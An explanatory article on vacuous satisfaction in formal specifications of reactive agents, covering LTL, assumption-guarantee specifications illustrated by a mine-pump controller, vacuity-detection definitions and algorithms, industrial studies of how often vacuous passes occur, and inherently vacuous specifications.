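# Vacuous Satisfaction and Environment Assumptions in Formal Specifications of Reactive Agents

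## If-then specifications and how they are checked

A reactive agent is a system, such as an operating system, a robot or a program that controls an industrial plant, that responds to its environment for as long as it runs. Engineers who need certainty about such an agent write its required behaviour as a logical formula, called a formal specification, and then try to prove that the agent satisfies it. The formula usually has an if-then form, in which the agent guarantees a certain result if the environment behaves in a certain way. An agent can satisfy such a formula without doing anything useful, because the "if" part may never come true. Computer scientists call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that part of the formula, typically the "then" part, played no role in whether the agent satisfied it.

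### Agents, environments and traces

*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) distinguishes reactive systems from programs that compute a final result and stop. A program that sorts a list can be judged by its output, but a reactive system has no final output, so its correctness depends on its behaviour throughout its run. Much of the literature calls the agent a "system" or "controller". The environment is everything that sends the agent inputs, including people and other agents.

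A common example is the controller of a mine pump. The pump has to remove water that collects in the mine, but running it while methane is in the air risks an explosion. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) models this with three variables, each true or false at any moment. The environment sets highwater and methane, and the agent sets pump.

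A state assigns true or false to every variable. A trace is an infinite sequence of states, one for each time step. One possible trace of the mine begins as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false. After step 4, all three variables stay at 0 forever.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highwater | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| methane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| pump | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

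The water rises at step 1 and the pump starts at step 2. Methane appears at step 3, and the pump is off by step 4. If an agent halts, theorists repeat its last state forever to make its trace infinite. Manna and Pnueli define a property as a set of traces, and an agent has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs, is a language for writing such properties. It adds operators about time to the ordinary connectives (¬ "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", → "implies"). A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at step 0.

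| Operator | True at step *i* when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ, "next" | φ is true at step *i* + 1 | X pump: the pump runs at the next step |
| F φ, "eventually" | φ is true at step *i* or at some later step | F ¬methane: the air is clear now or will be at some point |
| G φ, "always" | φ is true at step *i* and at every later step | G ¬methane: the air is clear now and for ever after |
| φ U ψ, "until" | ψ is true at some step *k* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every step from *i* to *k* − 1 | ¬pump U highwater: the pump stays off until the water is high, and the water does become high |
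| φ W ψ, "weak until" | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true for ever | ¬pump W highwater: the same, except that the water may never become high, in which case the pump stays off for ever |

Operators can be combined. GF ¬methane is true if every step has a clear step at or after it, so the air is clear infinitely often, although methane may return each time. FG ¬methane is stronger. It is true if the air stays clear from some step on.

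The two requirements on the pump, as Georgescu and colleagues state them, are

G(highwater → X pump)

G(methane → X ¬pump)

The X gives the pump one step to react. In the trace above, the pump is still running at step 3, when methane is present, but the second formula holds because the pump is off at step 4. The version of the mine pump in *DCSYNTH* (2019) is stricter and requires the pump to be off in the same cycle that methane leaks. The formula highwater → X pump is shorthand for ¬highwater ∨ X pump, so it is true whenever the water is low, no matter what the pump does next. The first requirement therefore does not constrain the agent at steps 0, 3 and 4 of the trace.

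Both requirements are safety properties. Leslie Lamport introduced safety and liveness properties in 1977. Informally, a safety property states that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property states that some good thing eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defined both formally. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, such as high water at step 7 followed by an idle pump at step 8. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. GF ¬highwater is a liveness property because the water can still recede however long it has been high. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, ¬pump U highwater is equivalent to the conjunction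 of ¬pump W highwater, a safety property, and F highwater, a liveness property.

While an agent is running, a monitor can detect a safety violation at the step where it happens. It can't detect a liveness violation this way because, as Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, if an event has not happened yet, the observer may not have waited long enough.

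Manna and Pnueli describe a designer who requires that no two processes use a shared resource at the same time but forgets to require that each interested process eventually gets its turn. A system in which no process ever uses the resource satisfies that specification. Likewise, a pump that never runs satisfies G(methane → X ¬pump). The other requirement, G(highwater → X pump), rules out the idle pump, and it can do so as a safety property only because it sets a deadline of one step.

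### Model checking and synthesis

Engineers use such a formula for one of two tasks. In model checking, they already have an agent, or a model of one, and want to know whether all its traces satisfy the formula. A model checker is a program that checks this exhaustively and returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is a trace the agent can produce that violates the formula.

Reactive synthesis starts without an agent. An algorithm takes the formula and a division of the variables into those the environment sets and those the agent sets, and tries to construct an agent. It looks for a strategy, a rule that fixes the agent's outputs from the inputs so far and leads to a satisfying trace whatever the inputs are. A formula is realizable if such a strategy exists. This is a much stronger condition than having a satisfying trace. For example, many traces satisfy G ¬methane, but no pump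 controller can ensure it, because the environment sets the methane variable.

LTL synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. Synthesis and model checking also work well together. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a large language model wrote a candidate circuit, a model checker tested it against the formula, and the language model used any counterexample to try to repair the circuit. With GPT-5.5 and two rounds of repair, this method solved 1,467 of the 1,586 benchmarks from the 2025 synthesis competition, while the best dedicated tool solved 1,297. When no agent could realize the formula, the language model had to write a strategy for the environment that defeats every agent, which the model checker could also verify. In both cases, only the model checker provides assurance that the answer is correct.

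Whichever task the engineers start from, the proof covers only the formula. Maoz and Ringert's 2019 paper on *Spectra*, a specification language for synthesis, describes a Lego forklift robot whose plain-language requirements included avoiding obstacles, picking up and dropping cargo only at stations, and always continuing to make deliveries. An early synthesized controller commanded a lift when the robot had already lifted its cargo, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. The specification had not ruled this out, so they added a guarantee that the forklift never lifts while loaded and never drops while empty.

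### Assumptions and guarantees

No algorithm can synthesize the mine-pump controller from its two requirements alone. If the water is high and methane is present at the same step *t*, the first requirement forces pump to be true at step *t* + 1 and the second forces it to be false. The environment sets both highwater and methane, so it can cause this conflict at step 0 whatever the agent does. The two requirements together are therefore unrealizable.

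Georgescu and colleagues therefore add an assumption, which they describe as a simplification:

G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane)

If high water and methane never occur together, a strategy is easy to find: when the water is high, the pump runs at the next step, and otherwise it stays off. The specification also contains the assumption G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater), where Y refers to the previous step. It states that after two consecutive steps of pumping, the water is no longer high at the next step. The strategy doesn't use this assumption, but it becomes important when the designer also requires that high water always clear eventually, which is a liveness requirement. If high water and methane can coincide, an endless leak would keep the pump off forever, so the liveness requirement needs yet another assumption. Georgescu and colleagues choose GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane): infinitely often, the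 air is clear of methane for two steps in a row, which is long enough for the pump to bring the water down. *DCSYNTH* uses different assumptions for the same mine. It assumes that a leak lasts at most a fixed number of cycles and that leaks are separated by a minimum number of cycles, two and six in one of its test cases.

Few interesting guarantees can be kept against every behaviour of an environment that the agent does not control, so specifications usually need assumptions about the environment, as the mine's does. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013), which concerns a fragment of LTL with efficient synthesis, observes that initial specifications are often unrealizable, in many cases because they lack adequate assumptions. In *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016), the missing assumption is that a packet which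 a sender transmits repeatedly will eventually be acknowledged. The forklift specification assumes that the station sensor's reading does not change when the motors stop, and that the lifting motor acknowledges a command after finite time.

Some assumptions restrict the environment too much. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives a specification in which the environment can keep the grant signal low forever by always sending a cancel signal. Assuming G ¬cancel makes the specification realizable, but it forbids the environment from ever cancelling.

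With the assumptions in place, the full specification is a single formula,

assumptions → guarantees

and the arrow obeys the same rule as before: it is true whenever its left side is false. The difference is that both sides now describe the whole infinite trace. For the mine pump, with the two assumptions of the original specification, the four possible cases look like this.

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Specification | A trace of the mine |
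|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | satisfied | The water rises in clear air, the pump starts at the next step, and the water recedes |
| true | false | violated | The water rises in clear air and the pump stays off |
| false | true | satisfied | The pump runs on and on, and the water stays high |
| false | false | satisfied | High water and methane coincide, and one guarantee breaks whatever the pump does |

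Three of the four cases count as success. Bloem and colleagues present these cases as a payoff matrix with one 0 and three 1s, and object that it gives an agent no reason to prefer the cases in which the guarantees hold. They accept the implication as a notion of correctness, but consider it a very incomplete notion of what anyone wants from a system. Their example has the same form as the mine example. An agent must grant two kinds of request, but never both at the same time, and the designer assumes that the two kinds never arrive at the same time. If they do so even once, the formula allows the agent to ignore every request from then on, and a synthesis algorithm that minimizes circuit size may well take advantage of this.

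The plain implication also ignores the order of events. If high water and methane first occur together at step 1,000, the assumption is false for the whole trace, so the implication holds even if the pump sat idle during high water at step 3. A stricter reading, common for the GR(1) fragment, requires the agent to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions.

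Georgescu and colleagues ran a controller synthesized from the original specification in a simulated mine. They judged it by the relaxed standard they later use to repair the specification, which requires pumping only when the water is high and the air is clear of methane. The controller's success rate was 1.00 under conditions where the assumption held and 0.00 under conditions where high water and methane could coincide.

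An agent can satisfy an if-then specification without providing the intended guarantee in four ways. First, the trigger may never occur in the system being checked. For example, if a broken methane sensor always reads 0, G(methane → X ¬pump) passes however the pump behaves. Second, the assumptions may contradict each other, so that every system satisfies the specification. This would happen to the pump's specification if an engineer added the assumptions that the water is always high and that methane is always present, because no trace can meet both along with G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane). Third, the agent may itself make the assumptions fail. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a coach who promises the owners a win provided that no player is injured, and then injures one of the players in the last few minutes. Fourth, the real environment may not meet the assumptions. In *Learning to adapt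 GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) see this danger especially where engineers have chosen assumptions to make a specification realizable rather than because they are true.

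## Requirements that a given system passes trivially

The requirement G(req → F grant) means that every request eventually receives a grant. Suppose an engineer checks it on a three-state model of a server.

| State | req | grant | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | 0 | 0 | idle, self-test |
| self-test | 0 | 0 | logging |
| logging | 0 | 0 | idle |

A server has three states, and the variable req is false in all of them. The model checker therefore proves that req → F grant holds at every step of every trace, even though the server never grants anything. The engineer may have forgotten to connect the request input.

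Replacing grant with false in G(req → F grant) shows that the model passes trivially. F false is false at every step, so the requirement becomes G(req → false), which is equivalent to G ¬req, and the model satisfies that too. No consequent is harder to satisfy than false, so the original pass did not depend on grants.

If the environment can set req freely whenever the server is idle, G ¬req fails, and the model checker returns a trace containing a request as a counterexample. The original requirement also fails because the server has no state in which it grants anything, a defect that the vacuous pass had hidden. If the engineer adds a state with grant = 1 that the server enters after every request, the original requirement passes and G ¬req still fails. The counterexample to G ¬req is now a witness, a trace on which a request arrives and a grant follows.

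Vacuity in this sense relates a formula to a system: G(req → F grant) passed vacuously on the first model and non-vacuously on the last. (Some specifications are vacuous in every system that satisfies them, and engineers can find those without any system at hand.)

### The replacement test

Beatty and Bryant described the simplest case in 1994 under the name antecedent failure. It occurs when a system satisfies a formula G(p → q) because p is never true. Engineers can guard against it by manually writing an extra check that each antecedent becomes true, and the commercial tool FormalCheck included such "sanity checks". Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003), in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, still considered this rather unsystematic approach the prevailing one in industry.

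Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh gave a general definition of vacuous satisfaction in 1997 and a fuller account in 2001. Let φ[ψ ← ψ′] be the formula φ with its subformula ψ replaced by ψ′. Then ψ does not affect φ in a system M if M satisfies φ[ψ ← ψ′] for every formula ψ′. M satisfies φ vacuously if it satisfies φ and some subformula of φ does not affect φ in M. They also introduced witness formulas. A system satisfies φ non-vacuously exactly when it satisfies both φ and its witness formula. If φ requires a server to answer every request, the witness formula is true when some trace contains a request.

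The definition covers infinitely many replacements, but Kupferman and Vardi showed in 1999 that testing one is enough for each occurrence of a subformula, and that the occurrence's polarity determines which one. An occurrence is positive if it lies under an even number of negations and negative otherwise. The left side of an arrow counts as one negation, since a → b abbreviates ¬a ∨ b. If a positive occurrence becomes true at fewer steps, the whole formula can only become harder to satisfy. The constant false is true at no step, so it is the hardest replacement, and a system that passes with it passes with any other. For a negative occurrence, the constant true is the hardest replacement.

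In the mine pump's methane requirement, G(methane → X ¬pump), both variables occur negatively because methane is on the left of the arrow and pump is negated.

| Replaced by true | Strengthened formula | A system that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| methane | G X ¬pump | A pump that never runs |
| pump | G ¬methane | A mine model with no methane in it |

The second row of the table shows antecedent failure. The first row is the idle pump again. A search for triggers that never occur would not find this case, because methane may well occur in the model.

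Each replacement requires one more run of the model checker. To get a yes or no answer, an engineer only has to replace the individual variables, because if a subformula does not affect the result, neither does anything inside it. The methane requirement therefore needs two extra runs, and a formula with thirty occurrences of variables needs up to thirty. The 1997 algorithm needed only one extra run per formula, because it replaced only the smallest subformula that its rules classed as interesting. It worked on a part of CTL, a logic whose formulas quantify over the possible futures of a state. In CTL, AG p means that p is true in every state the system can reach, and AX p means that p is true in every possible next state. Kupferman and Vardi's method applies to all of CTL\*, which includes both CTL and LTL, and can check every occurrence of a subformula.

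### Variables that occur twice

Replacement by true or false works for one occurrence at a time. It breaks down when the question is whether a variable matters and that variable occurs with both polarities. Take a requirement that an alarm stays on once it has come on:

G(alarm → X alarm)

Replacing both occurrences of alarm in G(alarm → X alarm) with true gives G(true → X true), and replacing both with false gives G(false → X false). Every system satisfies both formulas, so alarm would count as irrelevant in every system under this test, even though the original formula constrains alarms. Armoni and colleagues, most of whom worked at Intel, encountered this problem in practice with Intel's specification language, ForSpec, which had operators such as exclusive "or" under which even a single occurrence of a subformula has no polarity.

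They reconsidered what "does not affect" means. They replaced alarm with a fresh variable x and required G(x → X x) to hold however x behaves. Whether it holds depends on how freely x may vary, and they compared three options.

| Definition | What x may be |
|---|---|
| Formula vacuity (the 1997 definition) | Anything that a formula of the logic can express about the system |
| Structure vacuity | Any assignment of true or false to the states of the system |
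| Trace vacuity | Any assignment of true or false to the steps of a trace |

The definitions disagree on a model with a single state, where the alarm is always on. Under structure vacuity, x has a single value in that state, so it never changes, G(x → X x) holds, and the pass is vacuous. The pass is also vacuous under formula vacuity, because the rest of the trace is the same from every step, so any LTL formula has the same value at every step. Under trace vacuity, x can be true at step 0 and false at step 1, which violates G(x → X x), so the pass is not vacuous.

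Armoni and colleagues prefer trace vacuity because, under the other two definitions, the verdict can change when the model changes in ways that have nothing to do with the formula. For example, adding a clock whose variable tick alternates between 0 and 1 doesn't affect how the alarm behaves. But G(tick → X tick) is false, so alarm now counts as relevant under formula vacuity. It also counts as relevant under structure vacuity, because the model now has two states and x can be true in just one of them. Under trace vacuity, the verdict is the same with and without the clock.

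Whether a formula is vacuous also depends on which operators the logic includes. Consider the formula X q → XX q on a system where a variable start is true at step 0 and nothing changes after step 1. Any LTL formula with only future operators has the same value at steps 1 and 2, so no replacement for q makes X q → XX q fail, and the formula is vacuous. If the logic also includes the operator Y, "at the previous step", then Y start is true at step 1 and false at step 2. Replacing q with Y start makes the formula fail, so it is no longer vacuous.

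Trace vacuity also takes little computation to decide. The engineer adds a variable x to the system, lets it take any value at each step, and checks φ[ψ ← x] on the enlarged system. A symbolic model checker has only this one additional variable to handle. Deciding structure vacuity is co-NP-complete in the size of the system, which Armoni and colleagues consider completely impractical, and they found no complexity bounds for formula vacuity with mixed polarity.

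Armoni and colleagues recommend running both the trace vacuity check and the check on single occurrences, and leaving it to the user which alerts to ignore. Each check can give a warning where the other gives none. In a one-state model where the alarm is always on, replacing only the first alarm in G(alarm → X alarm) by true gives G X alarm, which the model also satisfies. The occurrence check therefore gives a warning, while trace vacuity does not. The warning is reasonable, because the alarm is on from the start and never comes on during a run. For G(p → p), which is true whatever p is, trace vacuity gives a warning, but the occurrence check may not, because either occurrence can matter when the other is held fixed.

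In CTL, trace vacuity has a weakness of its own, according to Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*. Their example is

AG(AX p ∨ AX ¬p)

which states that the next value of p is always determined: from any state, either all possible next states have p or none has. Start again from a model with one state that leads to itself. There is only one possible next state, so any x that replaces p satisfies the formula, and p counts as irrelevant even if x can vary from step to step. Now split that state into two identical copies, either of which can follow the other or itself. The system behaves exactly as before, and no formula of CTL\* can distinguish the two models. But x can now be true in one copy and false in the other, so the formula with x fails and p counts as relevant.

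Gurfinkel and Chechik therefore define vacuity over all models bisimilar to the given one, meaning that each model can match every move of the other, including its branching. They call this bisimulation vacuity. By their definition p matters in both models. Bisimulation vacuity agrees with trace vacuity on LTL, and with the original test when the subformula occurs only once. In general, detecting it is EXPTIME-complete for CTL and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL\*. For formulas that quantify only over all futures, however, detecting a vacuous pass reduces to ordinary model checking. Requirements on reactive agents usually take that form, so the harder cases seldom arise in practice.

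Later work extended the idea to other languages. *Regular Vacuity* (2005) applies it to the regular expressions in industrial languages, and *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) gives a check for requirements written as automata. *Timed Vacuity* covers requirements with time bounds and examines whether the bound affects whether the requirement is satisfied. According to *Timed Vacuity*, most industrial model-checking tools now include some form of vacuity detection.

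### How common vacuous passes are

The most quoted figure in this literature comes from the 1997 IBM paper, which reports that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Both claims summarize several years' experience at one laboratory, and the passage that later papers quote gives no sample, count of designs or comparison to support them. The 20% figure also covers only first runs, when the models are roughest.

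In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), Purandare and Somenzi ran a thorough vacuity check, with every occurrence of a variable replaced, on 588 formulas for 88 models. Of these formulas, 470 passed. The check generated 2,880 strengthened formulas, and 547 of them also passed. Those 547 came from 100 different original formulas, so 21% of the formulas that passed, or 17% of all the formulas, passed vacuously. The 1997 IBM algorithm, run on the 411 formulas in its scope, found only 34 vacuous passes.

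The study's 21% doesn't confirm IBM's 20%, because the two numbers measure different things. IBM's narrower check found 34 cases, about 6% of the 588 formulas. The 88 models are a research collection that includes a tic-tac-toe game and a vending machine as well as bus protocols and floating-point multipliers. Other people had probably debugged many of them already, which would explain a lower rate than in new designs. The passes are also unevenly spread. Six of the 88 models account for 375 of the 547 passing formulas, and 53 models have none. The study shows that vacuous passes occur in many verified models and that the count depends heavily on how thorough the check is, but its results don't give a rate for hardware projects in general.

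Purandare and Somenzi's case studies are more informative about what the passes mean. In a floating-point multiplier they examined the formula

AG(START ∧ valid(x) ∧ valid(y) → valid(z))

according to which valid inputs x and y at the start of an operation imply a valid output z. Here "valid" excludes denormals, a class of very small numbers that the multiplier did not support. The trigger does occur in the model, in the first clock cycle, so the IBM algorithm reported no problem. Of the 24 replacements in the thorough check, 20 produced a vacuous pass. The causes turned out to be a missing value for one of the multiplier's inputs, an overflow that could corrupt the top bit of the exponent, and the fact that z was valid at all times, so the formula did not need its trigger.

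A second circuit tracks the minimum and maximum of a stream of numbers. The check found no error in it, but showed that the top bits of the two stored values are enough to recognize a reset, which allowed Purandare and Somenzi to strengthen the requirement. They found a case of noise in a model of the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which neighbours at a round table share chopsticks. The requirement described each philosopher as thinking, holding the left chopstick, holding the right one or holding both, while the model stored one bit per chopstick. The vacuous passes showed only that the requirement could be written more briefly in terms of the bits. Forty of the 547 passes come from one model of the philosophers and are probably of this kind.

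Purandare and Somenzi state that most vacuous passes led to better verification. They support the claim with worked examples but do not classify the 100 formulas by whether an engineer would have changed anything.

Armoni and colleagues looked for the source of vacuous passes in their own work at Intel. Engineers there often had to cut parts out of a processor model, or add assumptions about its inputs, before the model checker could handle it. Vacuity checks were most useful when a cut or an assumption had removed something important. In one design, a wrong environment assumption had fixed a signal at false, so a requirement passed vacuously and its proof gave no assurance about the design.

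In the same case, the engineers could see immediately what was wrong when the check replaced a whole condition in the requirement, but the strengthened formula was much harder to read when the check replaced one variable deep inside another condition. Armoni and colleagues therefore start with the largest subformulas and move to smaller ones only where the larger ones affect whether the requirement holds. In the worst case, this takes twice as many runs as checking only the variables.

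### What the check costs

In a naive thorough check, the number of evaluation steps grows with the square of the formula's length. Purandare and Somenzi reduce this by checking the formula and all its strengthened versions in one pass, from the variables upwards. A strengthened formula is true only in states where the original is true, so the algorithm can compute the smaller set of states first and use it as a starting point for the larger one, which takes less work. In most of their experiments the thorough check took about as long as plain model checking, and occasionally less. The exceptions included the vending machine, where some strengthened formulas were harder to check than the original.

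Intel's measurements on processor designs were less encouraging. Armoni and colleagues compared the time to model check a property with the time to check all of its strengthened versions.

| Property | Strengthened formulas | Time for the property (seconds) | Time for the strengthened formulas (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| check internal sig | 5 | 1,936 | 2,051 |
| lsd indication | 17 | 1,699 | 2,265 |
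| directive | 4 | 611 | 16,132 |
| forbidden start | 2 | 532 | 1,859 |
| nested start | 22 | 737 | 11,017 |
| new code | 31 | 1,265 | 1,765 |
| pilot session | 129 | 5,429 | timed out after 67,126 |

The number of formulas does not reliably predict the checking time. Checking the 31 formulas for "new code" took only slightly longer than checking the property itself, while checking the four for "directive" took 26 times as long. Much of this time can be saved. If a pass is not vacuous, every strengthened formula is false, and the tool needs only one counterexample to refute each. Armoni and colleagues gave the four "directive" formulas to a second model checker, built to find counterexamples of limited length, and it refuted all of them in 25 seconds. It is much less suited to proving a formula true, as is needed when the pass is vacuous, and on four of the seven properties it had not finished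 after eight hours.

### Which vacuous passes matter

By the mid-2000s, the definitions of vacuity had become more general and, in some logics, took much more computation to check. Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah objected in *Temporal Antecedent Failure* (2007) that engineers did not need this generality, and developed the objection further with Fady Copty in *Vacuity in practice* (2015). Studies had reported that verifiers do not consider every detected vacuity a problem, so a user might wait a long time for results that did not interest her, such as the one for the dining philosophers.

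Shoham Ben-David had co-written the 1997 paper, which claimed that vacuous passes always point to a real problem. The two positions are compatible, because the 1997 algorithm replaced a single subformula and so found little besides missing triggers. Cases like the dining philosophers problem came from the more thorough checks.

Ben-David and colleagues' remedy is to narrow the check to what they call temporal antecedent failure, an extension of antecedent failure to triggers that unfold over time. An illustration is the requirement

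G((req ∧ X ack ∧ XX data) → XXX done)

in which a request, an acknowledgement and a data packet at successive steps trigger a "done" signal at the step after. Suppose that requests are frequent in the model but the acknowledgement always comes two steps later instead of one. A check that requests occur would find nothing wrong, yet the trigger as a whole never completes. Industrial specification languages such as PSL and SVA make triggers of this kind easy to write, because an engineer can use a regular expression as the "if" part, and the "then" part applies from the point where the expression ends.

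To check a property, a model checker typically builds an automaton that tracks how far a trace has progressed through the property's pattern. *Vacuity in practice* shows how to use that same automaton to determine whether the property passes vacuously and explain why. This added negligible running time in the experiments. In the authors' experience, this type of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property.

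That claim rests on experience, as IBM's did, and concerns only false alarms. A narrower check also misses more problems. The multiplier's trigger was a condition on a single step, and it did occur, so a check for temporal antecedent failure would presumably have missed the overflow in the exponent, as well as the idle pump in a mine full of methane. Which check is better depends on how much the engineers have time to read. On a new design with hundreds of properties, they will look at an alarm that is nearly always right. The thorough check fits better later, when somebody has time to ask whether each property could be stronger. Both camps agree that a check should report a trigger that never occurs. Without at least that check, a disconnected server can pass verification just as a correct one does.

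### What a non-vacuous pass leaves open

Passing the test means only that every part of the formula makes some difference to its truth in the model. It is a weaker result than it sounds. Suppose that the server has two clients and the requirement is

G((req1 ∨ req2) → F grant)

Suppose the requirement is G((req1 ∨ req2) → F grant). In the model, client 1 sends one request, receives a grant and sends no more requests. Client 2's input is disconnected, so req2 is always false. Replacing grant by false gives G ¬(req1 ∨ req2), which fails because of client 1's request. Replacing either request variable by true gives GF grant, which fails because there are no grants after the first. All the strengthened formulas fail, so the pass is non-vacuous, even though the server's response to client 2 is untested. To catch the disconnected input, the vacuity test needs a separate requirement for each client,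 G(req1 → F grant) and G(req2 → F grant).

The test also cannot detect missing requirements. If the server issued grants in its logging state without any request, G(req → F grant) would still pass, and non-vacuously as long as real requests also occur. Engineers look for such gaps by measuring coverage, which means changing the model and counting how many of the changes make some formula fail. Purandare and Somenzi contrast this with vacuity detection, which changes the formula and keeps the model fixed. If an engineer adds a spurious grant to the model and every formula still passes, no requirement forbids grants without requests.

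A witness is a trace of the model in which a request arrives and the server then grants it, and it may be the only such trace among millions. If the model is a simplification that allows more behaviours than the real system, the witness may be one that the real system cannot produce.

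## Specifications that are empty for every system

The replacement test needs a system to run on. Engineers who use synthesis have no system yet, only a formula, and the algorithm builds any defect in the formula into the agent. Some of these defects are visible in the formula alone. In 2008, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, defined what it means for a formula to be vacuous without reference to any system. A formula φ is inherently vacuous if it has a subformula ψ for which

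φ ≡ ∀x. φ[ψ ← x]

The variable x varies freely, as in trace vacuity, and ≡ means that exactly the same systems satisfy both formulas. An engineer could put anything in place of ψ and the requirement would stay the same. Their example is

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

A grant has to follow whether or not busy is true, so the formula means GF grant, and busy plays no part in it.

Fisman and colleagues expect this pattern when several people each specify one part of a design. For example, one engineer requires a grant in the first mode of operation, another requires a grant in the second mode, and a third states that the system is always in one of the two modes. They also expect it from mistakes. A beginner who wants to state that an error signal stays on once it has come on might write G(error → (error U error)), which every system satisfies because error U error is true whenever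 error is true.

### Why one subformula is always to blame

A specification φ can also be defined as empty if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues proved that this definition is equivalent to the other one, although it looks weaker because the irrelevant subformula could differ from system to system.

Suppose that no subformula of φ is replaceable in the sense above. Then for each subformula ψ, some system satisfies φ but has a trace on which replacing ψ makes φ fail. The proof combines these systems into one that can start in any of them. Each trace of the combined system comes from one of the original systems, so the combined system satisfies φ. It also has, for each subformula, the trace on which replacing that subformula makes φ fail. The combined system therefore satisfies φ non-vacuously, so φ is not vacuous in every system.

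The formula p ∨ q shows why the combination is necessary. A system with a single trace satisfies it either by having p at step 0, which makes q irrelevant, or by having q, which makes p irrelevant. Every such system therefore satisfies the formula vacuously, even though p ∨ q cannot be simplified. If a system has one trace that begins with p alone and another that begins with q alone, both variables matter. An agent that responds to inputs has several traces even if it is deterministic, so the theorem also applies to deterministic reactive agents.

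The check itself is a search for a trace. The strengthened formula always implies φ, so only the converse is in doubt. A solver looks for a trace that satisfies

φ ∧ ¬φ[ψ ← x]

and if there is none, φ is inherently vacuous because of ψ. This is an ordinary LTL satisfiability problem, one for each subformula. For a given subformula the problem is PSPACE-complete, the same as satisfiability. The question of whether φ has any such subformula is also solvable in polynomial space, but Fisman and colleagues left open whether it is as hard.

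For synthesis, the comparison should cover only agents that face every possible input, which makes more formulas equivalent. For example, pump ∨ X methane requires the pump to run now or methane to appear at the next step. The formula is not vacuous as a statement about traces. But the environment sets methane, and the agent has to choose before it sees the next input. The agent can guarantee the formula only by running the pump now, so for agents the formula is equivalent to pump. Detecting this kind of vacuity takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does checking realizability.

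Fisman and colleagues also include a variant that requires less than equivalence and reports a formula if some stronger version of it is still realizable. For G(req → F(grant1 ∨ grant2)), it reports that an agent could answer every request with grant1 and never give grant2. The designer may not want to limit the agent to either kind of grant, but the report may lead her to require both. This variant is likely to raise many alarms, because most if-then requirements can be satisfied trivially.

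### Two bad assumptions for the mine pump

Suppose that an engineer adds the assumption G ¬methane to the mine pump's specification, perhaps because the mine has new ventilation.

The guarantee G(methane → X ¬pump) now has no effect, since every trace that meets the assumptions also meets it, whatever the pump does. Replacing X ¬pump with false strengthens the guarantee to G ¬methane, which the assumptions already contain. The strengthened specification is therefore equivalent to the original, so the specification is inherently vacuous. A synthesis algorithm may return a pump that never stops. The older assumption G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) is also redundant, because it follows from G ¬methane.

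Suppose instead that a second engineer worries about vacuous passes and wants to be sure that both triggers occur. She adds

GF(highwater ∧ methane)

The added assumption states that high water and methane occur together infinitely often, while the existing assumption states that they never do. No trace meets both, so every agent satisfies the specification, including one that ignores its inputs. Replacing both guarantees with false would not change this.

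The usual sanity checks on a whole specification find neither mistake, because the full formula is satisfiable and realizable with either assumption added. The engineers have to check the formula's parts separately with a solver. The table gives the results for the original specification and for the specification with each assumption added.

| Does any trace satisfy this? | Original | With G ¬methane | With GF(highwater ∧ methane) |
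|---|---|---|---|
| assumptions → guarantees | yes | yes | yes |
| assumptions | yes | yes | no |
| assumptions ∧ F methane | yes | no | no |
| assumptions ∧ ¬G(methane → X ¬pump) | yes | no | no |
| assumptions ∧ ¬G(highwater → X pump) | yes | yes | no |

The test in the second row detects the contradiction but not G ¬methane, which is consistent with everything else. To detect that mistake, the engineers need the third row, which tests whether the trigger can occur, or the fourth, which tests whether the guarantee can fail under the assumptions or holds whatever the agent does.

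The contradiction matters less under the stricter reading common for GR(1), because the pump would still have to keep its two safety guarantees until high water and methane first coincided. However, a liveness guarantee would not constrain the pump at all.

Guarantees can also be consistent but empty. G(highwater → X pump) and G(highwater → X ¬pump) can both hold, but only if the water never rises. A realizability check exposes the conflict, because the environment can raise the water. An engineer who is only model checking a finished design normally has no reason to run that check, but can instead check whether any trace satisfies both requirements together with F highwater.

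### Models that have no runs

The model can also contain a contradiction. Many model checkers let engineers write assumptions as constraints on the model's steps, and discard every step that breaks one. Suppose the mine model starts with high water, and an engineer represents a flood by adding the constraint that high water never recedes. The model already has a constraint that two steps of pumping bring the water down. The controller correctly pumps at steps 1 and 2. At step 3 the new constraint requires high water and the old one requires low water, so no run gets past step 2.

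The model now has no infinite traces, so a model checker that reports whether all traces satisfy a formula will report success for any formula, including false. A simple test is therefore to check the formula false and treat a pass as an error in the model.

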